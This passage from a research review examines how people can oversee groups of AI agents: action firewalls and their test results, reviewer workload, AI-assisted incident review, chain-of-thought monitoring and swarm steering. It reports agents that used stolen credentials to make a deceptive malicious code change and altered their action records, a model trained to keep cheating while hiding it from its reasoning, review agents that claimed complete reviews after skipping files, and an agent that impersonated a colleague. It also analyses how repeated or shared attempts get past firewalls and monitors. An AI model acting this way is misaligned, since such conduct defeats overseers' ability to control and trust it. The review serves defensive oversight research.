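| OpenAgentFlow | The hooks, the session memory and the rules | Each action, against the rules and values seen earlier | Every action that passes through a hook gets a check before it takes effect | Actions that avoid the hooks, disguised values, and errors by the language models |
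| FORGE | The hooks, the graph and the rules | Each action and everything that may have influenced it | No action that the rules forbid takes effect, if the hooks catch every action and the graph is accurate | Routes without hooks, and harm that the rules permit |
| Tether | The operating system, the inference of effects, and Lean | The observed effects of each command | The seven proven properties hold for any permitted sequence | Harmful content in permitted files, and rules that compare several runs |
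| Message firewalls | The form, the checking code, and the model that reduces detail | Every incoming field, and personal data before the assistant sees it | No free text from the other agent reaches the assistant | False information in a valid form, such as a wrong price, and mistakes in reducing detail |

All four guarantees depend on complete coverage. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent can act and conclude that five of them bypass every common firewall placement except the core of the operating system.

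Correct rules matter just as much, and language models often help write them. Sistla and colleagues used one to draft and refine their policy, and Abdelnabi and colleagues used one to derive the form and the privacy rules from example conversations. A proof about such rules applies to the rules as written, which may differ from what the owner wanted.

### Which tests contained groups?

Few of the tests involved several live agents. The most extensive group tests come from a fifth design, described in *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), which combines fixed checks, such as whether one agent may contact another, with language models that judge content. In the table, AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in documents and messages can redirect an agent.

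| Test | Agents | Effect on attacks or forbidden actions | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow, 300 cases | None live, only scripted records | Blocked 164 of 172 (95.35%) | Wrongly blocked 10 of 128 (7.81%) |
| OpenAgentFlow, 1,220 AgentDojo cases | One agent per case, recorded | Caught 340 of 352 (96.59%) | Interfered with 17 of 868 (1.96%) |
| FORGE, drug safety | Five live agents working together | Unauthorised lookups fell from 40 to 0 in 15 runs | All 15 answers stayed correct, and runs took about 8 seconds longer |
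| FORGE, AgentDojo | One live agent | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
| Tether, two coding benchmarks | One agent per run, recorded | Blocked 344 of 344 attack runs | Wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 runs (4.7%) |
| Message firewalls, 864 attacks, with GPT-5 | Two live agents on different sides | Privacy attacks succeeded in 10% of cases, down from 85%, and manipulation in 3%, down from 60% | Little change in task quality |
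| MAS-Guard, six benchmarks | Groups in four, single agents in two | Attack success fell by 71.5–86.3% | Within the normal variation of unguarded agents |

Chen and colleagues also ran the 300-case suite on AgentSpec, an existing system that checks agents' actions against rules. When AgentSpec had access only to the current action, it blocked none of the 172 forbidden ones. With the same rules and a list of everything earlier in the session, it blocked 162. OpenAgentFlow, which keeps more elaborate records, blocked only two more, so most of the benefit came from having any shared memory of the session.

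The 1,220 cases test judgement well, but they don't test group control, because each has its own session and nothing one agent did could affect the decision about another. The results do show the value of using several stages. When the larger language model judged every case alone, it caught 98.58% of unsafe actions, slightly more than the full system, but it interfered with 11.41% of safe ones. The full system sent only 41% of the cases to the larger model.

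OpenAgentFlow did worse with live agents on simulated Android phones, where it blocked 82.5% of attacks. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because some agents never attempted the leak their script called for. Its evidence on chains of agents comes mainly from scripted cases and includes only three longer chains.

FORGE's drug-safety test used a group of agents that work together to search official drug labels for evidence that a medicine causes a particular outcome. One of the agents needs a supervisor's approval before it looks anything up. Without enforcement, the agents often skipped this step. When FORGE blocked a lookup, it returned an explanation, and the agents obtained approval and tried again. But the test included no attacker, and the agents had no reason to look for a way around the rule.

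On AgentDojo, FORGE stopped most attacks, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. Stricter rules that forbade important actions after any contact with untrusted text lowered the completion rate to 33.2%. An owner might accept that loss for payments but is unlikely to accept it for all of an agent's work.

Tether's perfect score covers only attacks in which it could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues note that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, which no system of this kind can make. They also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may perform somewhat worse on new tasks. The runs were recordings, so no agent could respond to a refusal.

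The message firewalls faced a live opponent that could adapt during a conversation but had only one assistant to target. GPT-5's results were better than those of some other models. Privacy attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 still succeeded in 16.8% of cases across all three subject areas, even with both filters.

### Why a rate per attempt misleads

A block rate of 95.35% leaves a single forbidden attempt with a 4.65% chance of success. With a group, the owner needs to know whether any attempt will succeed. If a firewall blocks each attempt with probability *b*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

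1 − *bⁿ*

If attempts are independent and the firewall blocks 95.35% of them, OpenAgentFlow's rate, the chance that at least one of 50 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.9535⁵⁰, or about 91%. The chance passes 50% at 15 attempts. To keep it below 5% for 50 attempts, the firewall would have to block about 99.9% of them.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAgentFlow's misses followed a pattern. Its first two stages alone blocked all 162 ordinary forbidden actions in the test suite but missed all ten in which the data was disguised. The full system blocked two more, apparently from those ten, so its 95.35% block rate depends on how many disguised cases the researchers chose to include. A group of agents that always disguised the data would usually get past the firewall, while a group that never did might always be blocked.

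The next table shows how the outcome depends on the relationship between the agents' attempts, assuming they can try only the 172 forbidden cases, eight of which pass.

| How the 50 attempts relate | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each is an independent random choice | 91% | 2.3 |
| All 50 are the same attempt | 4.65% | 2.3, but in practice none or all 50 |
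| Agents share what they have tried and never repeat it | 94% | 2.3 |
| Agents choose at random until one succeeds, then all copy it | 91% | 31 |

Correlated failures thus make a breach less likely but much larger when it happens. Sharing a success, by contrast, doesn't change the chance of a first breach, but it raises the number of successes from about two to about 31. The July attack on Hugging Face grew in a similar way after one agent's first success.

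Explanations of refusals helped FORGE's agents obtain approval, but they could also help a group that is looking for a gap learn faster.

However, the formula does not account for the warning that refusals give the owner. If the boundary suspended the whole group at its fifth refusal, the chance that an independent attempt had already passed would be only 21%. This rule would also cause more false alarms. At the 7.81% rate of wrongful blocks in the same suite, a well-behaved group would reach its fifth refusal after about 64 harmless actions, and someone would have to review the case.

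### Fixed rules and model judgement

Repeated attempts affect fixed rules and language models differently. A fixed rule produces the same decision whenever the action and the recorded history are the same, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a refused action. But any agent that learns of a gap in the rule can use it until someone closes it.

A language model may give different verdicts on the same action. When Sistla and colleagues ran the automated checks from Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacks that Tether had blocked, the checks could reach different verdicts on the same run. If a model wrongly approves a particular action one time in ten, an agent that submits the action ten times has a 65% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A firewall can prevent this by storing the first refusal and applying it to the whole group, provided it identifies later requests as the same action.

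In that comparison, the model-based checks caught 91.6% of the attacks with their default instructions and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave the model Tether's policy in writing, wrongful blocks fell to 3.5%, below Tether's 4.7%. But the model then caught only 89.2% of the attacks, partly because it sometimes allowed connections that the policy prohibited.

Fixed rules are therefore the better choice wherever someone can state exactly what must not happen, such as salary data leaving the company. Models are still necessary where harm depends on what the content means, such as when an agent writes damaging code in a file it is allowed to edit. MAS-Guard combines the two by always applying the strictest verdict. A model can then block more actions but cannot allow one that a fixed rule has blocked, so its errors can stop legitimate work but cannot weaken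 the rule.

### What a convincing group test would need

The test should use live agents that share files and messages, notice when the firewall blocks something, and can tell one another what they learn. It should also vary the size of the group, because a firewall that works against five agents may fail against 500. Some of the agents should be closed to inspection by the owner. Kachuee and colleagues allow for outside services of this kind, and MAS-Guard can check the messages of these services but not their internal steps.

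The results should distinguish, as *SafeFlow* (2026) does, between dangers visible from a single agent's position and dangers that appear only when the firewall combines steps by several agents. Otherwise, a high average could come entirely from the first, easier kind. The tests also need to pair each forbidden use of data with a matching permitted use, as Zhang and colleagues do.

The score would be more trustworthy if the people who write the firewall's rules did not see the test cases beforehand. Testers should also record from outside the firewall which actions took effect, since the firewall's own log cannot include actions that bypassed it.

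Finally, the test should count breaches per group run. Agents that learn from one another do not provide independent evidence, so a thousand attempts in one run cannot replace many separate runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs end in a breach, testers would need 59 runs in a row without one. FORGE's 15 drug-safety runs without a breach are compatible with a true breach rate of up to 18%, and nobody was attacking the group in those runs.

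## How much of a group's activity can people review and understand?

When a firewall cannot settle a case, it often passes the case to a person. This helps only if that person has time to review it and can understand what the agents were doing. Most evidence on how well people do this comes from studies of one person overseeing one agent, which is the easiest version of the job.

### Why approval weakens with volume

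Before the purchasing manager can judge an order, she has to recall what the agents are trying to do, how far they have got and what they have already done. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver needs all of this at every decision, and that current interfaces provide little of it. If she spends four minutes recovering the context and one minute judging each order, she can handle 12 requests an hour. If she skips the context, she can handle 60, but she can only judge whether each order looks normal.

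Two biases push the reviewer towards the faster method. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming a view, and approval prompts usually show the decision first.

People also lose track of a process that mostly runs without them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews decades of research and describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. Automation also frees people for other tasks, which then divide their attention. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous, and making a system more transparent helps only when somebody is looking at it. The review lists managing several AI systems at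 once as a problem that still needs research.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work. Before the agent started, the developers put a lot of effort into restricting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. They did most of their checking at the end by reviewing the code, which they found hard because they had not written it. They also had to review everything again after the agent fixed a fault, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

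To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that they had not known a month earlier.

Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched, although good models tend to make the same mistakes.

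These shortcuts are not necessarily careless. One participant read and approved every line in serious projects, and others relaxed their review mainly when building prototypes. We cannot tell from the interviews how many faults got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The participants also gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they did not need to watch them. When an orchestrator divides the work among a group of agents, the person in charge may not be able to keep the tasks small.

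### A test with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checking misses. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

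In one task, for example, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance was zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal it.

Participants failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows where their checking failed.

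| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly everyone checked something, so the main difficulty was knowing what to check. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

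A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that figure comes from only six people.

Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably identify the people who fixed a defect, and those people spent more of their time not typing. Feedback on missed defects looks more useful to an employer than measuring how busy reviewers are.

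The result depends on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so the overall figure is not a general rate of human error.

### When 1,200 agents ask for review

Suppose that 1,200 agents, about as many as used OpenAI's message board, each take 100 safe actions an hour. A firewall wrongly holds 1.96% of these actions for review, which is the rate at which OpenAgentFlow interfered with safe actions in one of its tests. The number of cases that people receive each hour is

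1,200 × 100 × 0.0196 = 2,352

At one minute per case, reviewing each hour's cases would take 39 reviewers working without breaks, or about 118 people to cover a full day in three eight-hour shifts. At five minutes per case, which leaves some time to recover the context, it would take 196 reviewers working at once.

Suppose the agents also attempt 12 harmful actions an hour, and the firewall holds all of them for review. One in 197 cases would then be harmful, so a reviewer who spends a minute on each would see a harmful one about every three and a quarter hours. Hidden defects were far more common in the coding study, where a third of the tasks contained one, yet participants failed to fix most of them.

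An owner can reduce the review load by sampling cases at random, grouping similar ones, or sending people only the riskiest. The table shows how much each method would save under plausible assumptions.

| Method | Assumption | Reviewers needed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | One minute per case | 39 | Rare harm among many routine cases |
| Random sample | 10% of cases, one minute each | 4 | 90% of one-off harms |
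| Grouping | 150 groups, three minutes each | 8 | An unusual case in an ordinary-looking group |
| Escalation by risk | The riskiest 5%, five minutes each | 10 | Harm that the software rates as low-risk |

Sampling is better at finding repeated actions than single events. If agents repeat the same harmful action 50 times, a 10% sample has a 99.5% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But a reviewer would need to see at least two of the eight laptop orders to suspect that they belong together, and the chance of that is only 19%. If actions are held for review, the 90% that nobody reviews must still be either released or refused. Releasing them lets most of the harmful ones through, while refusing them stops legitimate work. Sampling therefore suits audits of past actions better than decisions about pending ones.

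The manager sees one purchase of €36,000 if the software groups the eight orders by what the company is buying, but the orders may end up in eight different groups if it sorts them by supplier. Grouping also makes each decision affect more actions. With 150 groups, one careless approval releases about 16 actions on average.

Escalation by risk works well when few actions affect anything outside the group. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. Instead of looking Turner up, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the message affected anything outside the agent. A reviewer who saw just those two actions would have had a good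 chance of noticing the mistake. However, no rule based on the size of each order would catch the laptop orders.

### How much review do two similar systems need?

Software can also use an agent's stated confidence to decide what to escalate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not* with 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. In one audit, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, gives a verdict and states its confidence. If that confidence is below a chosen threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

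The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *r*

where *h* is the share of cases that go to people, *a* is the system's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and *r* is the reviewers' accuracy. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to show with 95% confidence that *R* was at least 76%.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases to qualify, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right in about 84% of the cases it handled itself and GPT-5.4 in about 78%, so Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used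 only five confidence levels and could qualify only by sending every case to a person.

The comparison assumes that people are right 90% of the time, a figure Chatrath and colleagues did not measure. With the same threshold, GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify if reviewers were right less than about 81% of the time, and Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify below about 68%. The coding study gives some reason to doubt the 90% figure, although its tasks were very different.

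Stated confidence has another weakness in a group because each agent can report only on its own part of the work. The paying agent could be completely confident about each of the eight laptop orders, and its confidence would be justified if its only task was to pay the correct supplier.

### One decision, many records

Even with enough time, a reviewer may not find the reason for a group's decision in any single record. The orchestrator's record shows that it split the laptop purchase, and the search agents' records show that stock was low. The paying agent's record contains eight valid instructions and eight correct payments, so someone who reads only that record will find nothing wrong.

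A joint plan can stay hidden in the same way. If one agent saves customers' names under reference numbers and another saves medical claims under the same numbers, sending both files to a contractor discloses who made which claim. To see this, a reviewer has to know that the files came from the same group and have matching numbers.

Wijk and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They reconstructed events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. But the agents' records showed only roughly when each run began and ended, and OpenAI said it could not recover the time of every action quickly enough. The investigators therefore estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI retrieved. Many records also had gaps, often because an agent's computing environment had been reset.

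An owner can avoid much of this work by logging which agent wrote each message and file, which agents read it, and when. The log can show how a decision developed, but someone still has to recognise the part that matters. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, analyse 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical mistake occurred about 18% of the way through the run, and the typical delay before it showed was about two-thirds of the run's length. A reviewer who starts from a bad result may therefore have to search a long way back.

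The answer people see may not come from any agent. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. This finding is more certain than the others because it came from a simple text search rather than Claude's judgement. The people who originally labelled those runs mostly blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

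### Messages that people cannot read

On OpenAI's main message board, agents wrote messages as folder names. A typical request gave the recipient, sender, subject and expected form of reply in capitals, with underscores between the words. Agents also developed their own vocabulary. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag in a way they thought would disqualify it.

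Outsiders found this hard to follow. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents also split files into fragments and posted each fragment as a separate entry. The 1.2 million entries that investigators examined contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, so anyone scrolling through the board would have seen mostly fragments.

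Much of this style comes from writing in folder names, which leave little room for prose. It does not show that the agents were trying to keep people from understanding them. But the investigators also had trouble understanding some of the agents' private reasoning, which was often terse, and they marked passages in their report whose meaning they were unsure of. Agents' language can therefore become hard for people to understand even when the agents are not trying to hide anything.

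One way to keep agents' messages readable is to require a fixed form, as the message firewall for travel bookings does. An owner could also test whether people understand the messages by showing them a sample and asking them to predict what the recipient will do next. If their predictions get worse over time, the language is drifting away from what people can understand.

Agents can also communicate without words. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers and normally converts the result back into words before another model reads it. In Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems (2025), Zou and colleagues had agents pass these numbers to each other directly. The agents produced more than 70% less text, and the groups were often more accurate. In Cache-to-Cache (2025), Fu and colleagues transferred such numbers between different models.

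Agents that exchange internal states instead of text work faster and lose less information. But the owner's log of these exchanges would contain only numbers, and a firewall that looks for salary data or forbidden instructions would have no words to check. Researchers can try to translate internal states into language, but then the reviewer has to trust the translation. For now, an owner who controls all the agents can refuse to connect them this way, though refusing will become more expensive if groups that exchange internal states turn out to be much cheaper to run.

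### What happened when AI reviewed the July attack

When there is too much material for people to read, the obvious solution is to have AI read it. Wijk and colleagues did this with most of their records, which numbered about 1,300 and were often millions of words long. Their analysis agents often managed other agents. The investigators say they could not otherwise have done the work in the time they had.

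The review used about $400,000 of free computing, or roughly $300 for each agent's record. At that price, reviewing 20,000 similar records would cost about $6 million. Most records would be shorter and cheaper to review than these, but review on this scale would still cost a lot. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check closely.

The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. When the investigators used AI to search for records that agents had altered, it found 96 but missed alterations by the agent that had founded the main message board.

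More troublingly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. It argued that the other agents on the board had approved the change and that, as far as the agent proposing it knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

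The investigators saw no sign that either analysis agent had lied. This is only partly reassuring, because a reviewer that believes an offender's excuses can mislead people as badly as one that lies. The bias may also affect findings that nobody rechecked, since analysis agents chose many of the incidents the investigators read.

Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing their instructions, but they still think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. For an owner, though, the relevant comparison may be a person who has one minute per case.

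### Can people rely on the chain of thought?

A reviewer who can read an agent's chain of thought may learn what it intends before it acts. OpenAI had used software to monitor this reasoning mainly in its internal coding agents, and less in research work such as the tests that led to the July attack. It now plans to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools. Its monitors check reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

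The July attack is a good argument for this plan, because agents wrote openly about what they were doing and OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert before the breach. Reasoning also shows things that actions do not, such as whether an agent requesting a software package needs it or is looking for other agents. OpenAI's review of old reasoning also revealed the rise in serious unauthorised communication during training.

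But the claim about July is based on a known attack that OpenAI assessed in hindsight. It doesn't show how often the same monitors would page staff about harmless work. If staff receive many false alarms, they have the same problem as the reviewers with 2,352 cases an hour.

It is less certain that the method will keep working, partly because written reasoning does not always reflect what drove an action. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as a general problem of oversight. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent's explanations were wrong about 10% of the time, although they always sounded confident.

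Training can also teach a model to hide its intentions. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought for reasons like this. That policy may become harder to follow as the company adds more checks on behaviour during training, because a check that rewards reassuring explanations could have a similar effect.

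The agents in July also seem to have assumed that nobody would read their reasoning. They worked hard to alter the records of their actions but showed little interest in altering their thoughts. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Later models may learn from published accounts of the attack that companies do read models' reasoning. A model that reasons in internal states instead of words would also leave a monitor with little to read.

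A group is also harder to monitor than a single agent because no one chain of thought has to contain the whole plan. An agent that faithfully explains why it saved a file may not know what another agent will do with it. Monitors would need to read related chains of thought together, along with the messages that connect them.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is still worth using despite these doubts, but not as the only safeguard. It would have helped in July. An owner can test whether it still works by regularly giving agents hidden opportunities to break a rule and counting how often their reasoning reveals the breach.

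### What would show that AI-assisted review can be trusted?

A high accuracy figure would not be enough. If agents' work is acceptable 95% of the time, a reviewer that approves everything is 95% accurate and useless. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a reviewer accepts work that is wrong. The chance that a case is wrong and still gets through is

P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

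where the second term is the share of wrong work that the reviewer accepts. To measure this term, testers can plant known violations in realistic records. Some should be joint plans in which each agent's part looks innocent, and each should have a harmless counterpart so that testers can count false alarms too. If the reviewer caught 299 planted violations in a row, testers could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind.

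Shared errors also limit what a second AI reviewer adds. If each reviewer misses 10% of violations, and the second misses 60% of those the first missed, 6% get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Giving the second reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which the best vote-counting rule wrongly blocked 7.4% of correct payments. A rule that counted independent sources of evidence was equally safe and wrongly blocked 0.9%.

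Testers also need to know whether the AI read everything. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents in 68% of runs skipped some files they were supposed to review. In most of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. A simple check is to scatter random codes through the records and require the AI to report them all, although finding a code does not prove the AI understood the surrounding text.

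The July investigation suggests a test for misleadingly mild accounts. One group of people would read a random sample of full records, without seeing the AI's summary, and rate how serious the conduct was. A second group would rate the same conduct from the summary alone. If the second group consistently gave milder ratings, the summaries would be hiding something important, even if every sentence in them was true. The sample must be random because an AI that chooses which records people check can hide its own errors.

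A test of an AI reviewer should include the people who will make the decisions, with a realistic workload and realistically few violations. An AI reviewer that performs well alone could still make oversight worse if its summaries encourage people to stop checking the agents' activity themselves. The test should therefore compare people alone, the AI alone, and both together on the same cases. Owners would have to repeat it whenever they changed the reviewing model or the agents under review.

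## What do robot swarms show about steering many agents at once?

To control a group, people must be able to direct it as well as review what it has done. Researchers have studied directing groups longest in robot swarms, where the robots coordinate largely among themselves and a person steers the group rather than each machine. Robots are also easier to analyse than language-model agents because engineers know the rule by which each robot moves and can therefore prove what a steering method can and cannot do.

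### Four ways to steer a swarm

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, and Egerstedt (2014), in *Human Interactions With Complex Networks*, describe overlapping sets of methods. The main ones are:

- **Commanding leaders.** A person drives one or a few robots, and the others react to them.
- **Setting boundaries.** A person marks areas for the swarm to search or avoid, or moves the robots at its edge. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks regions on a tablet, and the robots adjust their paths until the time they spend in each region matches the request.
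- **Changing shared parameters.** A person changes a number in every robot's program, such as the minimum distance it keeps from others. The effect on the whole swarm is hard to predict, so engineers mostly set these numbers during development.
- **Selecting a group behaviour.** A person picks a ready-made tactic from a "playbook", such as searching a building. Verbruggen expects this to be the usual method on the battlefield.

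All four are less direct than they look. A swarm is physically just individual robots, so nobody can send a command to the swarm as such. Even a playbook tactic is usually a collection of settings that engineers found by trial and error.

Steering a swarm as a group saves the operator effort. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) reports that under manual control, an operator's workload rises sharply as the swarm grows, but it can stay constant when commands address many robots at once. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people who steered a flock through a helper robot, much as a shepherd uses a dog, rated their workload at 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 for remote control.

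### What a leader can and cannot control

Suppose robots 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line along a road, at positions *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ in metres, and each senses only its immediate neighbours. One robot is the leader, and a person can put it at any position *u*. The other two are followers. A follower moves towards each neighbour at one metre per second for every metre between them, and these velocities add. A prime (′) marks a rate of change.

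If the leader is in the middle, each end robot senses only the leader:

*x*₁′ = *u* − *x*₁

*x*₃′ = *u* − *x*₃

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(*x*₁ − *x*₃)′ = −(*x*₁ − *x*₃)

The leader's position cancels out, so the gap between the end robots shrinks in proportion to e^(−*t*) whatever the leader does. A gap of 10 metres becomes 3.7 metres after one second and 0.5 metres after three. The person can move both ends together but cannot send one left and the other right.

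Now make robot 3 the leader:

*x*₁′ = *x*₂ − *x*₁

*x*₂′ = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*u* − *x*₂)

This time the person can choose a path for robot 1 and work backwards. The first equation gives *x*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₁′. Putting that into the second gives the path the leader must take:

*u* = *x*₁ + 3*x*₁′ + *x*₁″

The person can bring robots 1 and 2 to positions *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the same moment by picking a smooth path on which robot 1 arrives at *p*₁ with speed *p*₂ − *p*₁. Such a path exists for any two positions, so a leader at the end controls both followers separately.

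"Controls" here means only that the leader can bring the followers to any arrangement. They will not stay there, because they keep moving towards their neighbours, and few people could steer the leader along the required path with a joystick. Egerstedt points out that some networks may be easy for an algorithm to control but hard for a person.

The general rule concerns symmetry. *Further analysis on structure and spectral properties of symmetric graphs* (2022) uses equations that amount to

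*x*′ = −*Lx* + *bu*

where *x* lists the followers' positions, the matrix *L* records the links, and *b* marks which followers sense the leader. Suppose someone can swap some followers without changing the pattern of links, including links to the leader. If *P* is the matrix that performs the swap, then *PL* = *LP* and *Pb* = *b*. The difference *y* = *x* − *Px* then obeys

*y*′ = −*Ly*

Since *u* does not appear, the leader cannot affect that difference. *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Networks* (2016) credits this result to Rahmani and Mesbahi, who built on work by Tanner.

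Symmetry prevents full control, but a network without it can be uncontrollable too. A broader test sorts the robots into cells, with the leader in a cell of its own, so that all robots in a cell have the same number of neighbours in each of the other cells. If the sorting with the fewest cells puts two followers in the same cell, the leader cannot fully control the network. *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders* (2012) uses the number of cells in that sorting as an upper limit on how many independent quantities the leader can steer, including its own position. The lower limit is the number of different distances from the leader, measured in links and including zero. Both limits are two when the leader is in the middle of the line, and three, which is full control, when it is at the end.

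A leader with 100 followers that sense only the leader can therefore steer just two quantities out of 101. Adding links can reduce control. If robot 1 in the controllable line starts to sense the leader directly, robots 1 and 2 become interchangeable, and the person can no longer control them separately.

### Why it can help to wait

A command can also spread slowly along the line with a leader at the end. If all three robots start at the same point and the leader jumps 10 metres ahead, the last robot moves 4.6 metres in the first two seconds and takes about 8 seconds to come within half a metre of the leader. With ten followers instead of two, the last one takes about 145 seconds.

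An operator who checks the swarm after two seconds may conclude that the command was too weak and send the leader another 10 metres. The swarm then ends up 20 metres away, although the first command would have been enough.

Verbruggen notes that when a swarm has partly broken up, repeated orders to regroup can scatter it further. An operator sometimes gets a better result by leaving the swarm alone until it has settled, which researchers call "neglect benevolence". This is hard to do well because people struggle to judge a swarm's state from what they can see. The need to wait also makes swarms a poor choice for tasks that require constant or precisely timed control, which according to Verbruggen include many military tasks.

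### How many robots can one person manage?

A common estimate is the fan-out, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) gives as

*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator needs to get it going again. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is *NT*/*IT* + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10, because the operator has just enough time to serve nine other robots while the first one works.

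The formula assumes that the robots are alike and that attending to one does not affect the rest. Suppose instead that the robots depend on one another, so the operator has to spend 15 seconds checking each of the others after every command. With *N* robots, an interaction now takes 1 + 0.25(*N* − 1) minutes. For five robots that is two minutes, so attending to the other four takes eight minutes, which fits within the nine-minute neglect time. For six robots it is 2.25 minutes, and the other five need 11.25 minutes, which does not fit. The limit therefore falls from ten robots to five. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes raises it only to seven, whereas the formula gives 19.

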